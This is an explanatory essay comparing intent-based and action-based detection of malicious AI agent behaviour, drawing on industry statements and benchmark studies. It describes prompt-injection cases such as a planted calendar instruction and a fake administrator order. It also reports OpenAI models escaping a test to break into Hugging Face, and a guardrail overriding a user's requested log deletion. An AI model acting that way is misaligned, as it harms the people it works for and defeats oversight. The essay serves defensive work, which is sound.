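# Can intent-based detection of malicious AI agent behaviour be reliable?

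## What is intent-based detection, and why do security engineers disagree about it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. Companies now give agents real credentials and let them work with little supervision, so an agent that has been tricked or has misread its instructions can do a lot of damage before anyone checks. Security products try to detect such behaviour in two ways. Intent-based detection decides whether behaviour is malicious or unwanted by judging its purpose from context (who asked for what, and whether the action fits the request). Action-based detection makes the same decision by checking recorded operations (commands, file changes, network requests) against fixed rules or a baseline of past behaviour.

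The dispute over the two approaches became public in March 2026, when the chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, a large security company, said that reading intent is not a solvable problem. Several of CrowdStrike's competitors were launching products that month that they said could read intent.

### How an agent acts, and where a detector can sit

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it a block of text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model writes back either an answer or a tool call, a short structured command such as a search of the customer database. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads to choose its next step. One request can set off dozens of steps, and the user has usually specified none of them.

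Everything the model reads arrives as text, whether from the user or from a web page the agent just opened. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone tries to divert the agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it will read.

A detector can sit at several points in an agent's loop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with detectors at two of them. One scans tool output before the agent reads it and attaches a warning if the text looks like a hijacking attempt. The other is an intent classifier, a learned model that judges whether an action fits what the user wants and can block a risky action before it runs. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor reviews the sessions of internal coding agents after they end and passes suspicious cases to people.

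What a detector can do depends heavily on where it is placed. At the input, it has only text to judge because the agent has not acted yet. Just before an action, it has the proposed operation and the history behind it, but the agent must wait, and a wrong block interrupts legitimate work. After the session, a person has time to read the record carefully, but by then the money or the file is gone. Many companies seem to have settled for less than automatic blocking. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it.

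### One email, two detectors

*Beyond Authorization*, an essay from Zenity, which sells security for agents, gives the example of an agent that can read the customer database and send email. Those two permissions let an analyst get a summary of pending sales, but they also let an attacker steal customer records or a model mail a contract to the wrong person by mistake. Suppose the agent emails a file of customer accounts to an address outside the company.

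An action-based detector starts from the record of an operation: which agent acted, which file it sent, the file's size, the destination address, the time, and which program started which. A fixed rule might block customer files from going to any domain off an approved list. Without such a rule, the detector compares the operation with a baseline of the agent's past behaviour. It raises an alert if the agent has never mailed files to outsiders, but not if it has done so every Friday for months. Neither test depends on anyone's explanation for sending the file. But the records may look much the same whether a sales manager asked for the file to go to an outside auditor or a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation caused a similar file to go to a similar address.

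An intent-based detector examines the conversation as well as the action. In the auditor's case, it finds a request that names the file and the recipient, so it lets the message through. In the invitation case, the user asked for a summary of the week's meetings and never mentioned sending anything, so the detector flags the message. In the confused model's case, it finds a request to send a file, but to someone else. This distinguishes the cases more finely than the record of the action alone, but it depends on the user telling the truth. An employee who is about to leave for a competitor can type that the address belongs to the auditor, and a classifier that has only the conversation cannot check this, though the approved list of domains can.

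### Four things called "intent"

Security engineers disagree partly because "intent" can mean what the user wants, what the deploying organisation permits, what an outside attacker wants, or the goal the agent itself pursues.

*Governing AI Agent Behavior*, by three Microsoft employees (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), further divides the organisation's side into the purpose for which a developer built the agent, the role it fills in a particular company, and the company's policies. It gives policy the highest priority, followed by the role, the developer's design and, last, the user's wishes. On this view, an agent built to sort email should not send replies on its own, even if its user tells it to. The research firm Forrester has a similar set of layers and adds one for the course of action that the agent selects. Neither list includes the outside attacker. Forrester insists that "a prompt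 is not intent", because an agent can stick to its task and still break policy at every step.

These senses differ a great deal in how much evidence they leave.

What the organisation permits is the easiest to establish because someone can write it down in advance, though often nobody has. Zenity advises companies to start by recording a one-sentence purpose for each agent, because a detector cannot identify a departure from a purpose that no one has stated. Strictly speaking, this is a question of authorization, the explicit or delegated permission that makes an action legitimate, and not of anyone's state of mind.

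The user's request shows part of what they want, but it can be vague. Anthropic describes a user who said "cancel my job" without specifying which one. The agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic made its classifier conservative, so it treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This handles vague requests, but not users who lie.

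The attacker is usually absent from the conversation, and the evidence is planted text or an action that makes no sense for the task. A detector may recognise an attempt to redirect the agent without identifying the attacker's goal, and that is often enough. Detection is difficult because the attacker writes the text and has a strong incentive to make it look ordinary.

The agent's own goal is the hardest to infer. The available evidence is its pattern of actions and whatever reasoning it writes down. OpenAI's monitor reads that reasoning, while Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input because a persuasive rationalisation could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

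The agent's goal may also be the wrong thing to look for. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forrester thinks the models were trying to achieve their assigned objective and had no aim of hacking a company. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, similarly said in September that the agents were cheating on a test and did not want to do damage, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). If they are right, a detector that identified the agents' goal perfectly might have found no malice in a break-in that Hugging Face would certainly have wanted stopped.

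So it is probably more useful to ask whether anyone entitled to permit the action did permit it. Anthropic's engineers take a similar approach. They list four causes of dangerous actions (an overeager agent, an honest mistake, prompt injection, and a model with a goal of its own) and block the action in every case. A detector built this way may be able to identify what the organisation permits and, less reliably, what the user wants. It gets only traces of the other two, but it can block an action without diagnosing the cause.

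### The dispute of March 2026

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's technology chief, told VentureBeat (2026) at the RSA Conference, a large security industry gathering, that deception is "an inherent property of language". Anyone who judges an agent's purpose has to rely on language, or on behaviour that language has steered, and a speaker can always deceive. A thief can describe a theft as an audit, but the file still has to leave by some route. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," Zaitsev said. "Intent is not." By kinetic actions he meant what an agent does on a computer, which CrowdStrike records with a sensor on the machine.

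In a second interview, for TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense*, he said that an agent may intend to contact an untrusted server, because someone hijacked it or because it made something up, but this only becomes a problem if the company allows the connection. I think most engineers would grant that this position is stronger, but it is also different. He is arguing for enforcing a policy on actions, and he says little about how to recognise a bad action that the policy allows.

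Much of Zaitsev's argument depends on the word "observing". A sensor can record that a file went to an outside address, but a person or program still has to decide whether that was theft. According to VentureBeat, Zaitsev does this by comparing the activity with a behavioural baseline, which the method requires. Unusual behaviour is evidence of trouble, but it can mislead. According to a separate VentureBeat article, an agent running a person's browser looks the same as that person in most default logs. Zaitsev explains that tracing which process started which tells them apart, though this only establishes who acted, not why.

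The opposing camp argues that checking permissions is not enough. Proofpoint (2026), an email security company, announced an intent-based product on 17 March, complaining that existing tools show traffic and permissions but do not evaluate whether an agent's behaviour matches the user's original intent. A day later, Help Net Security's *Token Security advances AI agent protection with intent-based controls* (2026) reported another vendor's argument that two agents with the same permissions may act quite differently because they are pursuing different goals. Zenity makes the same point with its example of three uses of one mailbox. That month it also launched a product that follows whole chains of interactions, because misuse can look benign at each step, according to Help Net Security's *Zenity advances context-aware security for AI agents* (2026). Forrester joined this camp later, after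 the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that traditional controls record actions but not their purpose.

This is a good argument against relying on permissions, but a weaker one against relying on records of actions, because the same permissions can be used in ways that leave different records. The confused model sends the contract to an unusual recipient, and a thief may take forty thousand accounts when the analyst needed a summary. A detector needs to know the purpose only when honest and dishonest use leave the same or nearly the same record. That surely happens, but the strength of Zenity's and Proofpoint's case depends on how often, and neither gives a figure.

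Everyone in the dispute has something to sell. CrowdStrike would have a large advantage if the place to control agents were the endpoint (a laptop, server or other device on a network), because its sensor already runs on a very large number of them. CrowdStrike (2026) boasts in a press release of having "more endpoint real estate than anyone". Zenity sells "intent-aware detection" and advertises that the research firm Gartner praised it for this. Proofpoint made its statement to launch a product, after buying Acuvity, a smaller AI security company. Forrester sells no detector, but it does sell the full report on securing intent and advice to go with it. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but none of the arguments comes with a comparison of the two approaches on the same traffic.

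CrowdStrike's position has since become harder to distinguish from its rivals'. On 1 September 2026 it introduced Falcon Guardian, a product that links the prompt an agent received to the operations that followed on the machine. For the accompanying managed service, CrowdStrike (2026) promised that its analysts would use "rich runtime context to assess agent intent" and so separate legitimate activity from malicious behaviour. This is partly defensible, because the analysts are human and have system records, and Zaitsev's target in March was the vendor who analyses intent instead of watching actions. But he objected that language permits deception, and people reading prompts can be deceived too. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control* describes another CrowdStrike product, which learns how an agent and its owner normally behave. The rationale, which is close to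 what Zenity had been arguing, is that an agent can drift from its role without breaking any explicit rule.

Vendors of intent-based detection have also moved towards using both kinds of evidence, or were always closer to doing so than their slogans suggested. Help Net Security's *Lasso’s Intent Deputy secures AI agents through real-time behavioral intent analysis* (2026) describes a product that checks actions against an agent's authorized purpose but also builds "fingerprints" from past usage, which is a form of action-based detection. Zenity calls anomaly detection on tool calls the most promising runtime technique, and warns that vendors who rely on a single technique are usually overselling it. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) reports that by October SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, was offering a single view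 of what an agent was asked to do and what it did. Hardly anyone now proposes ignoring either kind of evidence. Security engineers still disagree about how much weight to give a judgment of purpose, and in particular whether that judgment should be enough to allow an action.

### What "reliable" could mean

Any detector can err in two directions, and it takes two numbers to describe how often. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the detector lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Here are invented counts for a company whose agents take 10,000 actions in a week, 50 of them harmful:

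| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All actions | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 5/50, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 199/9,950, or 2%. Even with a false-alarm rate this low, 199 of the 244 alerts, or about 82%, are false, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. People sometimes call this share a false-positive rate too. When Zaitsev told TechSpective that a detection with a 50% false-positive rate used to be too noisy to ship, he probably meant that half the alerts were false, which is much less serious than flagging half of all harmless actions.

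A detector's miss rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. Lasso claims 99.83% threat detection for its product, which corresponds to a miss rate of 0.17% on whatever Lasso tested. A detector that flagged every action would score 100% on the same measure, but it would also flag every harmless action.

With the two rates in hand, "reliable" can be split into four separate tests.

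**Repeatability** means giving the same verdict on the same input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's consistency by running each task several times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the share *p* of runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. The same measure works for detectors if *p* is the share of runs in which a detector flags a given email. Ten flags out of ten then score 1, nine score 0.64, and five score 0, no better than a coin toss. Zero flags out of ten also score 1, so a detector that misses the same theft every time is perfectly repeatable, and this test cannot replace the others.

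**Ordinary accuracy** means low miss and false-alarm rates on everyday traffic, where mistakes and accidents happen but nobody has designed the input to fool the detector. It includes stability under small changes of wording. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a question of how performance changes under paraphrases, format changes and tool failures. Rabanser and colleagues limit their study to this kind of natural variation and exclude adversarial attacks.

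**Adversarial accuracy** means low error rates when someone is trying to get past the detector. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic do not apply here. If the five missed actions in the table have something in common and an attacker finds out what it is, he could send only actions of that kind, and the detector's miss rate on his attacks would rise from 10% to close to 100%.

**A guarantee** is a claim about every input within a stated scope, and it follows from how the system works rather than from a sample of past cases. A mail server that refuses all outside addresses guarantees that an agent can't send a file out, provided that the rule has no bugs and the agent has no other way to send it. Engineers often settle for less. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is very demanding but is still an error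 rate rather than a guarantee. Guarantees also tend to be blunt, and this mail server would block a file meant for an outside auditor as well as a stolen one.

Zaitsev objected in March that the problem of intent "cannot be conclusively solved", in VentureBeat's paraphrase. If he meant that intent-based detection can't offer a guarantee, the claim is very plausible, but a buyer still wouldn't know whether the miss rate is 1% or 40%. The behavioural baseline his own method relies on would also fail that standard, since an agent can do harm while behaving as usual, and can change its behaviour for good reasons.

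## What does context reveal that the action alone does not?

Some harmful actions leave the same record as harmless ones. Suppose a customer-service agent issues 1,000 identical refunds in a month, 990 under authority delegated by a manager and 10 after she had withdrawn it. A detector that receives only the tool call and the refund amount gets the same input all 1,000 times. Letting such refunds through would miss all 10 unauthorized ones, while blocking them would also stop 990 that customers had a right to.

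Blocking some refunds at random doesn't help. If the detector blocks a share *q* of them, its false-alarm rate is *q* and its miss rate is 1 − *q*, so the two always add up to 1. A larger model or more training data would not change that sum, because nothing in the input separates the two kinds of refund.

Now give the detector the record of who delegated what and when, and suppose it misreads this 5% of the time in each direction:

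| Detector | Forbidden refunds missed (of 10) | Permitted refunds blocked (of 990) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allows every refund | 10 | 0 |
| Blocks every refund | 0 | 990 |
| Blocks half at random | 5 | 495 |
| Reads the context, 5% error each way | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The two rates now add up to 0.1 instead of 1. But the context reader makes about 50 mistakes, while a detector that allows everything makes 10. The context reader prevents 9.5 misses but adds 49.5 wrong blocks, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong block. That may not be true for small refunds, where a wrong block means an angry customer and a call to the support desk. It is much more plausible for bank transfers or deleted databases. Blocking everything becomes the better policy only when a miss does nearly 1,900 times as much harm as a wrong block.

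### How far the argument goes

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to agent security as a whole in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. A command to delete user data may be routine administration or an attack, so they argue that a defence that examines only the command must either block legitimate use or let attacks pass. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), by much the same group, defines security as a relation between an action and its context, so no action is secure or insecure in itself.

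One member of the group went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for prompt injection, and found a routine reason why a user might want each action. In one AgentDojo task, an attacker tries to make an agent send a user's passport and bank details to an outside address, but a traveller might ask for the same thing when an agency is preparing her visa application.

This is good evidence that a detector needs to know more than the type of action. It is weaker evidence about how often a detector will face two records it can't tell apart, because a real record would include the address, and a company may know whether that address belongs to a visa agency. The vendors who argue for reading intent don't give a figure for how often detectors face such indistinguishable records.

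Siu and colleagues propose that a detector check four things at every step: who issued the command, whether anyone authorized the agent's overall task, whether the action serves that task, and whether the information it carries may go where it is being sent. An agent that destroys a production database while trying to free up storage is still doing its authorized task, but a request for more disk space does not authorize destroying the database.

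This doesn't show that a language model should read the context. If the manager's withdrawal is recorded in a permissions database, ordinary software can look it up and be right about all 1,000 refunds. Siu and colleagues accept that traditional access control rests on the right concepts, but they object that current systems check whether an agent has permission to act without checking whether the command came from the user or from a document the agent was reading.

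A language model is useful when permission is given in an email or policy document, or depends on the task's purpose. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of deleting email, which may be fine for clearing out trash but wrong for erasing sensitive messages. They propose generating a policy for each task as it arrives, in a form that a person can check. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes a more static design, with fixed policies for each function grouped by the user's possible intents. Something still has to determine which intent applies.

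### Writing down what an agent is for

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tried to measure how much it helps to give a detector the agent's purpose. They used a language model to condense what a company has written about an agent into an Intent Profile, which lists the agent's mission, the work it may do, the tools and data it may use and under what conditions, and what it must refuse or pass to someone else.

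Where the sources conflict, the profile follows the order of precedence from *Governing AI Agent Behavior*, which puts the organisation's policy first. A lower source can fill gaps in a higher one, but it can't permit what the higher one forbids. The profile excludes the user's wishes, which came last in that order. The detector tests the user's request against the profile because the user may be mistaken or malicious.

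Copty and colleagues use the profile to define intent drift. Let *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) equal 1 if the agent's behaviour *a*ₜ at step *t*, given the context *h*ₜ at that step, is consistent with the profile *P*, and 0 otherwise. The agent preserves its intent if *C* = 1 at every step, and has drifted if *C* = 0 at any step. A malicious request is therefore not drift if the agent refuses it. An agent can also drift while staying within its permissions, by using a permitted tool for a purpose it wasn't given. In practice nobody can compute *C* exactly, so a detector estimates it.

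For their first experiment, the researchers built a benchmark of four classes of requests to 35 invented agents. Benign requests fit the agent's purpose. Out-of-scope requests don't fit it but are innocent, abusive requests deliberately try to repurpose the agent, and malicious requests aim to carry out an explicit attack. A program chose the agent, the action and the correct label for each case before a language model wrote the conversation. Of 1,000 candidate cases, 887 passed automatic checks and a review by a second model. The researchers then read 100 of those 887 and found 98 correctly labelled.

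They report the results as F1 scores. For any class, precision is the share of cases the classifier put there that belong there, and recall is the share of cases belonging there that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four F1 scores. All three classifiers below used the same model and received the same conversations:

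| Information about the agent | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Raw policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

Surprisingly, the raw context added only two points, while the profile, which is supposed to contain no new authority, added another 34. Without the profile, the classifier tended to call out-of-scope requests benign, perhaps because a configuration file describes what an agent does but leaves its limits implicit. If so, companies would gain more from stating an agent's limits explicitly than from giving a classifier every policy document they have.

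There are two reasons to discount the 34 points somewhat. The classifier with raw context labelled many malicious requests as merely abusive, which lowers its F1 but makes no difference to a company that blocks both. Microsoft also seems to have used the same model, MAI-Thinking-1, to write the profiles and to reject benchmark cases that didn't fit their labels, so the remaining cases may match how that model interprets each agent's purpose.

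The second experiment avoids this problem by using AgentDojo, which other researchers built. It runs agents for office work, travel, banking and messaging in a simulated environment, and a program then inspects the environment to check whether the attack succeeded. Copty and colleagues collected 10,536 usable runs, and the attack succeeded in 2,480 of them. Each monitor then read the finished runs and scored each one for maliciousness.

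The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen run with a successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor with the Intent Profile reached 0.949, compared with 0.897 for one with the agent's raw configuration and 0.843 for one with no context about the agent. All three also had the user's request. AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that compares what an agent does with what the user asked for, scored 0.909.

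AUROC measures ranking over all possible cutoffs, but a company has to pick one. At a cutoff of 0.5, the profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of successful attacks with a precision of 75.9%, and AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% with a precision of 95.9%. That works out to roughly 740 false alarms for the profile and 100 for AlignmentCheck, on about 8,000 runs where no attack succeeded. Copty and colleagues say the profile does better over most of the range, so a stricter cutoff would probably remove many of its false alarms, but someone would have to find that cutoff for each deployment.

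A company can learn little about ordinary work even from these false alarms, because only 97 of the "harmless" runs contained no attack. The rest were attacks that failed, and a security team might want to be alerted to those.

The agents and monitors in this test all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the attacks came from eleven fixed techniques. The researchers assume an attacker who knows the agent's purpose and tools, but they report no test in which the attacker used that knowledge to adapt an attack to the profile. AgentDojo also treats the user as trustworthy, so the evidence on misbehaving users comes only from the synthetic benchmark. That benchmark uses short invented summaries in place of company policies, but real policies are scattered over many documents and sometimes contradict each other.

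### The same operation under different permissions

A closer test of the refund argument would hold the operation fixed and change only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs. It places each of 50 operations, such as refunds, software deployments and updates to clinical records, in four contexts, two where the operation is permitted and two where it is forbidden. In one permitted case, an agent returns $75 to a customer's original card while an employee holds an active delegation for refunds of up to $100.

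Three people with security expertise labelled all 200 contexts independently and agreed unanimously on 186. They settled the other 14 by discussion. Forty of the operations made up the test set, which gives 160 inputs, half of them lawful. A guardrail (the usual name for a check placed in front of an agent's actions) that always gave the same answer would be wrong on 80. Jing and colleagues tested eight:

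| Guardrail | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations allowed (of 80) | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

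Qwen3Guard served as a control. It sorts text into fixed categories of unsafe content and has no interface for a custom policy. Its miss rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0 add up to 0.9, close to the total of 1 expected from the refund argument for a detector that ignores permission.

Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard both got all 160 cases right, so a language model can read a permission correctly from prose when the prose is truthful. This is important evidence against the view that intent-based detection can't work at all. But zero misses in 80 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4% for either model, and the uncertainty is larger than that figure suggests because the cases come in pairs that share an operation.

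Safeguard's perfect score didn't carry over to a different kind of policy. Jing and colleagues also tested three of the models on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that work out permissions from formal rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, with one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. Safeguard was right on 84.2%, and it wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including a woman's request to view an expense she had submitted. OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers, so a company doesn't need a language model to judge requests under policies of this kind.

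Verdicts also changed when the researchers repeated a test with a different seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. They asked Qwen3.5-9B for a plain verdict on the same 160 inputs three times. It allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden operations, and 57, 41 and 71 lawful ones, so a single run could have made it look either very safe or quite dangerous. Qwen3.5-27B, here without its reasoning mode, was much steadier. It allowed 1, 0 and 2 forbidden operations, and 74, 73 and 74 lawful ones.

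Some guardrails looked safe only because the software couldn't read their answers. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-9B had to list the policy's requirements and the evidence for each along with its verdict. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the model denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't parse the model's answers. The same fault stopped most of the 80 lawful operations, and only 10 went through.

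Forcing the model to write in a valid format raised the number of lawful operations allowed to 71, and it still allowed no forbidden ones. This set-up allowed 13 lawful operations that the plain verdict had not, but it no longer allowed two others, including Leah's $75 refund. A company that watched only the totals would not have noticed that a valid delegation had stopped working.

Adding a second reviewer to catch errors can block many lawful requests. Jing and colleagues calculated that, on the formal policies, requiring Safeguard to agree with every approval by Qwen3.5-27B would have removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests. Ignoring computing costs, this is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least 171 times as bad as a blocked lawful request. More than a third of the requests in that test were forbidden. If only 1% were, the break-even ratio would be near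 9,900 by their formula.

Adding a stronger reviewer, Qwen3.5-27B, after the weaker Qwen3.5-9B would have removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and only eight lawful ones. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on whether it catches the first one's errors and how many lawful requests it rejects.

The benchmark has some limits that favour the guardrails. Each case is a single decision, with all the relevant evidence in a short file rather than a long history. The researchers drafted the scenarios with help from AI, and all the experts who labelled them work in security, so a doctor might read the clinical cases differently.

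Other models do considerably worse, even with the deciding fact in front of them. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them small or built for speed, on 300 pairs of cases written to differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits a particular upload. The models had to allow or block the action in each case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 0.4% of the safe cases and 53.3% of the unsafe ones, and GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 0.6% and 59.4%. Some of the errors may come from flawed cases, since two human checkers both fully approved only 87.5% of the pairs they audited.

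Chen and colleagues measure how much a model's block rate rises when the fact changes from safe to unsafe. This equals 1 minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it applies directly to the refund example. A detector given only the action scores zero, and the imaginary reader with a 5% error rate scores 90 points. The six models scored between 53 and 73.

Scores depended heavily on the kind of fact that changed. They were between 84 and 95 points when an explicit rule changed, but only between 31 and 47 when the change concerned scope or consent (whether a destination, purpose or audience lay within what someone had agreed to). This is a problem for intent-based detection, which is supposed to answer questions of purpose.

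DeepSeek's error rates would still be tolerable for some purposes, such as small refunds. It would miss about 5 of the 10 forbidden refunds and block about 4 of the 990 permitted ones. That may well be better than the reader with 5% error, which would catch nearly all the forbidden refunds but block about 50 permitted ones.

The same study gives a reason for using a separate judge instead of relying on the agent to restrain itself. When Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek what it would do next, without asking for a safety verdict, it chose the unsafe action in 89.2% of unsafe cases, and GLM did so in 98.3%.

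### When purpose clears an action

Context can also show that an action is harmless when a rule would block it. In *IntentGuard*, Cong, Qiao and colleagues give the example of an agent that packs a computer's temporary directory into a backup archive. A guardrail with a static permission rule labels the command unsafe. But the user had asked the agent to clean up and free some space, and it is sensible to back up files before deleting them. A guardrail that is given the task can therefore allow the command.

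The IntentGuard system keeps the user's request word for word and compares the agent's plan with it. A second stage checks the tools the agent proposes to use, individually and in combination. If something looks wrong, the agent has to write a new plan.

The backup command is only an illustration. In tests with no attack, agents with IntentGuard completed 75.75% of their tasks, compared with 79% for undefended agents, so the checks slightly reduced useful work overall. In tests with attacks, IntentGuard cut the attack success rate from 71.45% to 6.15%. In a separate test with one simple type of attack, removing the comparison between plan and request raised the attack success rate from 4.75% to 26.25%, which suggests that much of the protection came from knowing the task.

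The system performed worst in system administration, the field the backup example comes from, where agents completed only 3.5% of their tasks, compared with 58% overall in the attack tests. Cong and colleagues think terse commands make intent harder to extract.

Another of their examples supports the idea less well than they seem to think. A user asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting all the logs in a system directory. IntentGuard rejects the plan as a permissions violation, and the agent clears the user's cache instead. Cong and colleagues count the task as completed. Refusing to delete system logs may be wise, but the user had asked for exactly that, and a general safety judgment overrode the stated purpose.

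### What the context has to be like

The refund argument applies to context as well as to actions. Suppose the detector receives no notice of 4 of the 10 withdrawals of permission. Those four refunds then match permitted ones in both action and context, so even a detector that interprets its evidence perfectly must either let them through or block permitted refunds too. Jing and colleagues gave their guardrails the evidence that settled each case, but in a company, the message withdrawing permission may be in a mailbox that the detector can't read.

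The relevant context may also come from an earlier session. Siu and colleagues imagine a legal research agent that learns the sealed identity of a witness while helping one lawyer on Monday, then reveals it on Friday to a lawyer on a different case. Friday's answer would look merely helpful to a detector that examines each session separately.

The context must also be true. An adversary can give a false explanation of why an action is legitimate, and the tests described here mostly assume that the policies and permissions are genuine.

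The source of an instruction matters too, because some text an agent reads cannot authorize anything. A web page may contain an order from an "authorized administrator" to delete the agent's stored summaries. If the user asked only for a summary of the page, that order is evidence of an attack and not of permission, however official it sounds.

Agents need outside material to do ordinary work, so an action that depends on it is not necessarily malicious. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up with a banking tool. Some guardrails remove pieces of text one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to an action, and they treat heavy reliance on untrusted text as a sign of attack.

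Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the authorized action stayed the same and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. The suspicion score rose in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The average increase was larger than when they replaced the action with one the user hadn't authorized.

The same confusion affects guardrails' decisions. AttriGuard, which tests whether an agent would still take an action with less outside influence, blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ahad and colleagues added AgentWatcher, which uses explicit rules to reason about the text influencing the agent, attack success fell from 16% to 0%, but the agents' measured utility fell from 60% to 28%. A detector must track what each source is entitled to decide. For example, the banking tool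 may supply Alice's account number, but only the user may replace Alice with someone else.

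## What can observing actions establish, and what does it miss?

An action-based detector works from what happened on the computer, so it doesn't need to settle whether a web page's "authorized administrator" is real. A sensor can record those events almost perfectly, but the detector can only judge them against a standard of what counts as wrong, which somebody has to choose.

### From a connection back to an agent

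The established tool for recording events is endpoint detection and response (EDR), a sensor on each laptop or server that logs activity and can stop it. Zaitsev told TechSpective that EDR has had more than 15 years to mature, though mostly against human attackers.

Suppose an agent on an analyst's laptop downloads exchange rates for a report. The sensor can trace the download back to the agent like this:

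1. The agent's software is already running as a process, the operating system's term for a program in use. Say it is process 410.
2. To run a command, the agent starts a shell. The operating system numbers this process 522 and notes that 410 started it.
3. The shell starts a download program, process 523, which opens a connection to an outside address and saves a file.
4. The sensor logs each event with the time, the process number, the full command and the user's account.
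5. Starting from the connection, the sensor follows the chain from 523 to 522 to 410, which it recognises as an agent.

If the analyst had run the download program herself, the chain would have led back to her own session. The method works only if the sensor recognises process 410 as an agent. According to VentureBeat, CrowdStrike's sensors detect more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' machines.

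A sensor on a laptop can trace the chain of an agent's actions only on that laptop. When the agent runs on a software vendor's servers, the sensor records little more than a connection to that vendor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that CrowdStrike prefers to monitor the endpoint because AI actions often ultimately run on a device. That's true of most coding agents, but probably much less true of an agent that issues refunds inside an online sales system.

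### From the record to a verdict

So far the sensor has only established that an agent's process contacted a certain address at a certain time. A company can reach a verdict on that contact by applying a rule or comparing it with a baseline of normal behaviour.

A rule could be a list of approved connections, like the one for outgoing email, and the same record would always get the same verdict. If the software checks the list before the operating system opens a connection, it can block the connection instead of just reporting it.

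A baseline takes longer to build because the software must first collect weeks of the agent's activity and summarise it in numbers. It then measures how far new activity differs from the usual. Suppose the agent has opened an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and today it opens 90. Its score is (90 − 40)/10 = 5, so a company that set its limit at 3 gets an alert. Real products track many quantities at once. VentureBeat advises companies to establish an agent's typical API calls (requests to other software), data access, systems and hours of activity before putting it into production.

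The arithmetic is exact, but it only measures how unusual the day was. The agent may have opened 90 files because the quarterly accounts were due. An agent that mails a contract to the wrong person may open one file and send one message, which barely changes these numbers. Zaitsev's claim that observing actions is a "solvable problem" is therefore convincing about recording what an agent did, but not about judging whether it was malicious.

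### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. Such a monitor has only the run so far. It can't use what the program will do later, or what it might have done instead. Schneider shows that a policy must then meet three conditions:

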